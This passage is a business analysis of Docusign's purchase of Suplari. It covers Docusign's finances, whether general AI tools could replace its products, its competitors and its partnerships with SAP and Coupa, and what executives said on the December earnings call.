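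Docusign can afford to try moving into procurement. Its earlier acquisitions, Seal and Lexion, together cost $353 million, slightly more than the $330.7 million in free cash flow that Docusign generated in the October quarter. Free cash flow is the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment and software. Docusign spent $274.7 million buying back its own shares in the same quarter. Unless Suplari was far more expensive than Seal and Lexion, the time that engineers and salespeople spend on it may be a greater burden than the purchase price.

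### Could general AI replace Docusign?

Some investors worry that AI will make Docusign's products cheap to copy. Coding agents can build much of a basic signing service, and general-purpose models can read a contract without special training. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI described DocuGPT, an internal tool that turned its own contracts into searchable data. Docusign's shares fell sharply, although OpenAI wasn't selling the tool.

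An older concern is that electronic signatures have become a commodity that buyers choose mostly on price. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DocuSign raises full-year FY2027 guidance across all three key metrics* (2026) attributes this persistent argument to unnamed pessimistic investors. It says the December forecasts challenge that view because Docusign raised its outlook for ARR growth, revenue and operating margin at once.

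Those forecasts are good evidence that the company as a whole isn't stalling. ARR grew by 8% in the previous financial year, and Docusign now expects growth of 9–9.25%. The forecasts are much weaker evidence about signatures, because they imply that ARR from everything outside IAM will shrink slightly. Some of that decline comes from customers who sign documents as before but now under an IAM plan. Total ARR could therefore keep growing even if signatures sold on their own had become a commodity.

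Docusign's management argues that copying the software wouldn't be enough. Its case rests on several advantages:

- **Agreements.** Customers had loaded more than 300 million documents into Agreement Manager by the September call.
- **Connections.** Docusign has more than 1,100 integrations with other companies' software.
- **Cost.** Thygesen said in June that Docusign had made its AI processing more than 50 times cheaper than sending prompts directly to large language models.
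- **Trust.** Management says that people respond more often and faster to signing requests from Docusign than to those from rivals, and that regulators recognize its signatures around the world.

Docusign's store of agreements is valuable both as training data and as an archive for customers. It may become less valuable as training data, because improvements in outside language models could reduce the accuracy gain that Docusign attributes to private contracts. The archive is harder to replace, because a company that copied its signed PDFs to another service would also have to rebuild the extracted fields, access permissions and approval steps that its staff rely on.

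Integrations take time to build and maintain, but AI is making that work easier for everyone. Thygesen said about 75% of Docusign's new code was AI-assisted, up from 60% a quarter earlier. A competitor can use the same tools to connect to the same systems, but it would still need agreements with some of the other vendors and years of experience with the faults customers run into.

The cost advantage matters most to customers with very large archives, because rereading thousands of contracts for each new question is expensive. Docusign's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing its service, supports the claim that its AI is cheap to run. Excluding stock compensation and certain other costs, this margin rose from 81.8% to 82.5% in the year to the October quarter, while use of the AI grew quickly. But the factor of 50 depends on which model Docusign compared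 its AI with and how efficiently it wrote the prompts, and Thygesen didn't specify either.

On the June call, Thygesen also cited a Deloitte study in which customers got a nearly 30% increase in return on investment from a complete AI platform, compared with 3% from separate AI tools. He called this a tenfold difference in value. The comparison can't establish that the platform caused the difference, because a company that can connect its departments through one system may already be better organized. Deloitte has also worked with Docusign on research about agreements, so independent evidence would be more persuasive.

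The question is more pressing because Docusign has opened IAM to other companies' AI through its MCP server. If the grocery chain connected Claude to both Docusign and its ERP system, Claude could look up the scanner discount in one and the invoices in the other, then calculate the overpayment. The chain might not need Suplari to check a single supplier.

A company with 5,000 suppliers would find it much harder to do without Suplari. A general AI assistant would have to match differently written names, remove duplicate payments and convert currencies before it could produce a reliable total, and it would have to repeat this for each question unless someone saved the results. Suplari does that work once and keeps the cleaned records. This may be the best defensive reason for the purchase, because it gives Docusign a second body of organized data that is easier for a general AI system to use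 than to recreate.

### Competitors in contracts and procurement

Companies from several parts of the software industry could offer the same comparison of contracts and payments. They start with different pieces of it.

| Type of company | Examples | What it starts with | What it needs to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic signatures | Adobe, Dropbox | Signed documents | Detailed contract terms and payment records |
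| Contract software | Icertis, Ironclad | Contract terms and amendments | Payment records |
| Procurement software | SAP Ariba, Coupa | Orders, invoices and some contracts | Records and contracts held elsewhere |
| Finance software with a contract product | Workday | Ledger entries and contract terms | Records from other vendors' systems |
| Spend analysis | Sievo, SpendSide | Cleaned payment records | Contract terms |
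| Legal AI | Harvey, Legora | Tools for reading and drafting contracts | Complete archives and payment records |
| General AI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Models that can work with either kind of record | Access to both, and cleaned data |

Companies that specialize in either contract software or spend analysis lack the other product, as Docusign did before it bought Suplari. They can buy a company that has it, form a partnership or let customers connect the two products. Icertis and Ironclad already sell to procurement departments and have sponsored research on the money companies lose through poor contract management, so they compete with Docusign for the same buyers using much the same argument.

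Workday, SAP and Coupa are in a stronger position because they can offer customers both contract storage and purchasing records. A company that keeps both with one of them may not need to connect a second system. Docusign's advantage over them is that many companies already use it to sign contracts of every kind, including those that procurement teams never see.

Several of these competitors are also Docusign's partners. By June, Docusign had announced connections between IAM and legal tools from Anthropic, Harvey, Legora and Thomson Reuters. It later added one for Google's legal AI, according to AlphaSense. These connections let Docusign keep the contracts even when a customer prefers another company's assistant. They also let lawyers do more work without opening Docusign, which could make it harder to charge them for Docusign's own assistant.

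### Partners that sell spend analysis

Docusign's most delicate partnerships in procurement are with SAP and Coupa, because both companies hold the purchasing records that Suplari needs and also sell their own spend analysis.

On October 26, 2026, eight days before it announced the Suplari deal, Docusign (2026) said that SAP would sell IAM products as solution extensions, which are products that another company develops and SAP offers to its own customers. Docusign gains access to SAP's sales force, and SAP gains signing and contract features it doesn't have to build. The first product in the announcement handles signatures and agreements in SAP's sales software, so it doesn't compete directly with SAP's procurement tools.

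Docusign's partnership with Coupa is closer to Suplari's work, because the Docusign-Coupa connector links purchase requests to contracts. In June, Thygesen called Coupa a "spend management leader", according to MarketBeat's transcript. Five months later, Docusign bought Suplari, whose software can take records out of Coupa and analyze them elsewhere.

Customers with several systems have the best reason to buy Suplari. Suppose the grocery chain's American stores use SAP, its Canadian stores use Oracle and its head office buys through Coupa. Each vendor's analysis is likely to work best on the records in its own system, but the chain needs a total across all three, and Suplari has connectors for each. If the chain used only SAP and kept its supplier contracts there too, SAP could make the comparison with fewer connections to maintain, and Docusign would have to offer better analysis or a lower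 price.

Suplari's partners could also hinder it by changing how outside software reads their data, charging more for access, or recommending their own analysis when a customer's contract comes up for renewal. They have reason to be careful, because customers regard their purchase records as their own and want to use them in other programs. If a partner restricts access, Suplari can still accept Excel and CSV files, though manual exports are slower and people forget to make them.

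For now, Docusign, SAP and Coupa probably gain more from cooperation than from a dispute. SAP has just agreed to sell Docusign's products, and spend analysis is a small part of what SAP and Coupa offer. That could change if Docusign began using Suplari to manage purchase requests and approvals as well as analyze past spending. Managing requests and approvals is central to Coupa's business, and Suplari already advertises an agent that can start a request for bids.

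### What executives said on December 3

Suplari doesn't seem to have been a major topic on Docusign's December 3 earnings call. 金融界's report on the call covers IAM's growth, AI agents and the new forecasts, but doesn't mention the acquisition. The report is short, so Suplari may still have come up.

Docusign described Suplari as an "AI-native procurement intelligence company" in the day's written results and listed the purchase near its new PDF editor, according to EconoTimes. 24/7 Wall St. grouped the acquisition with the MCP server as part of Docusign's push into AI agents. Neither article gives a sales target for Suplari or a release date for a combined product.

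Thygesen spent more time on whether Docusign can make money from AI. He said early use of the MCP server had exceeded the company's expectations among customers of every size, without any marketing. The number of accounts using it each month tripled between July and October, and the number of operations AI systems carried out through it rose more than sevenfold. Docusign gave no starting numbers for either, and neither measures revenue. The company can charge for heavier use through a credit-based IAM plan it introduced in the spring, but it hasn't said how much of the new activity customers pay for.
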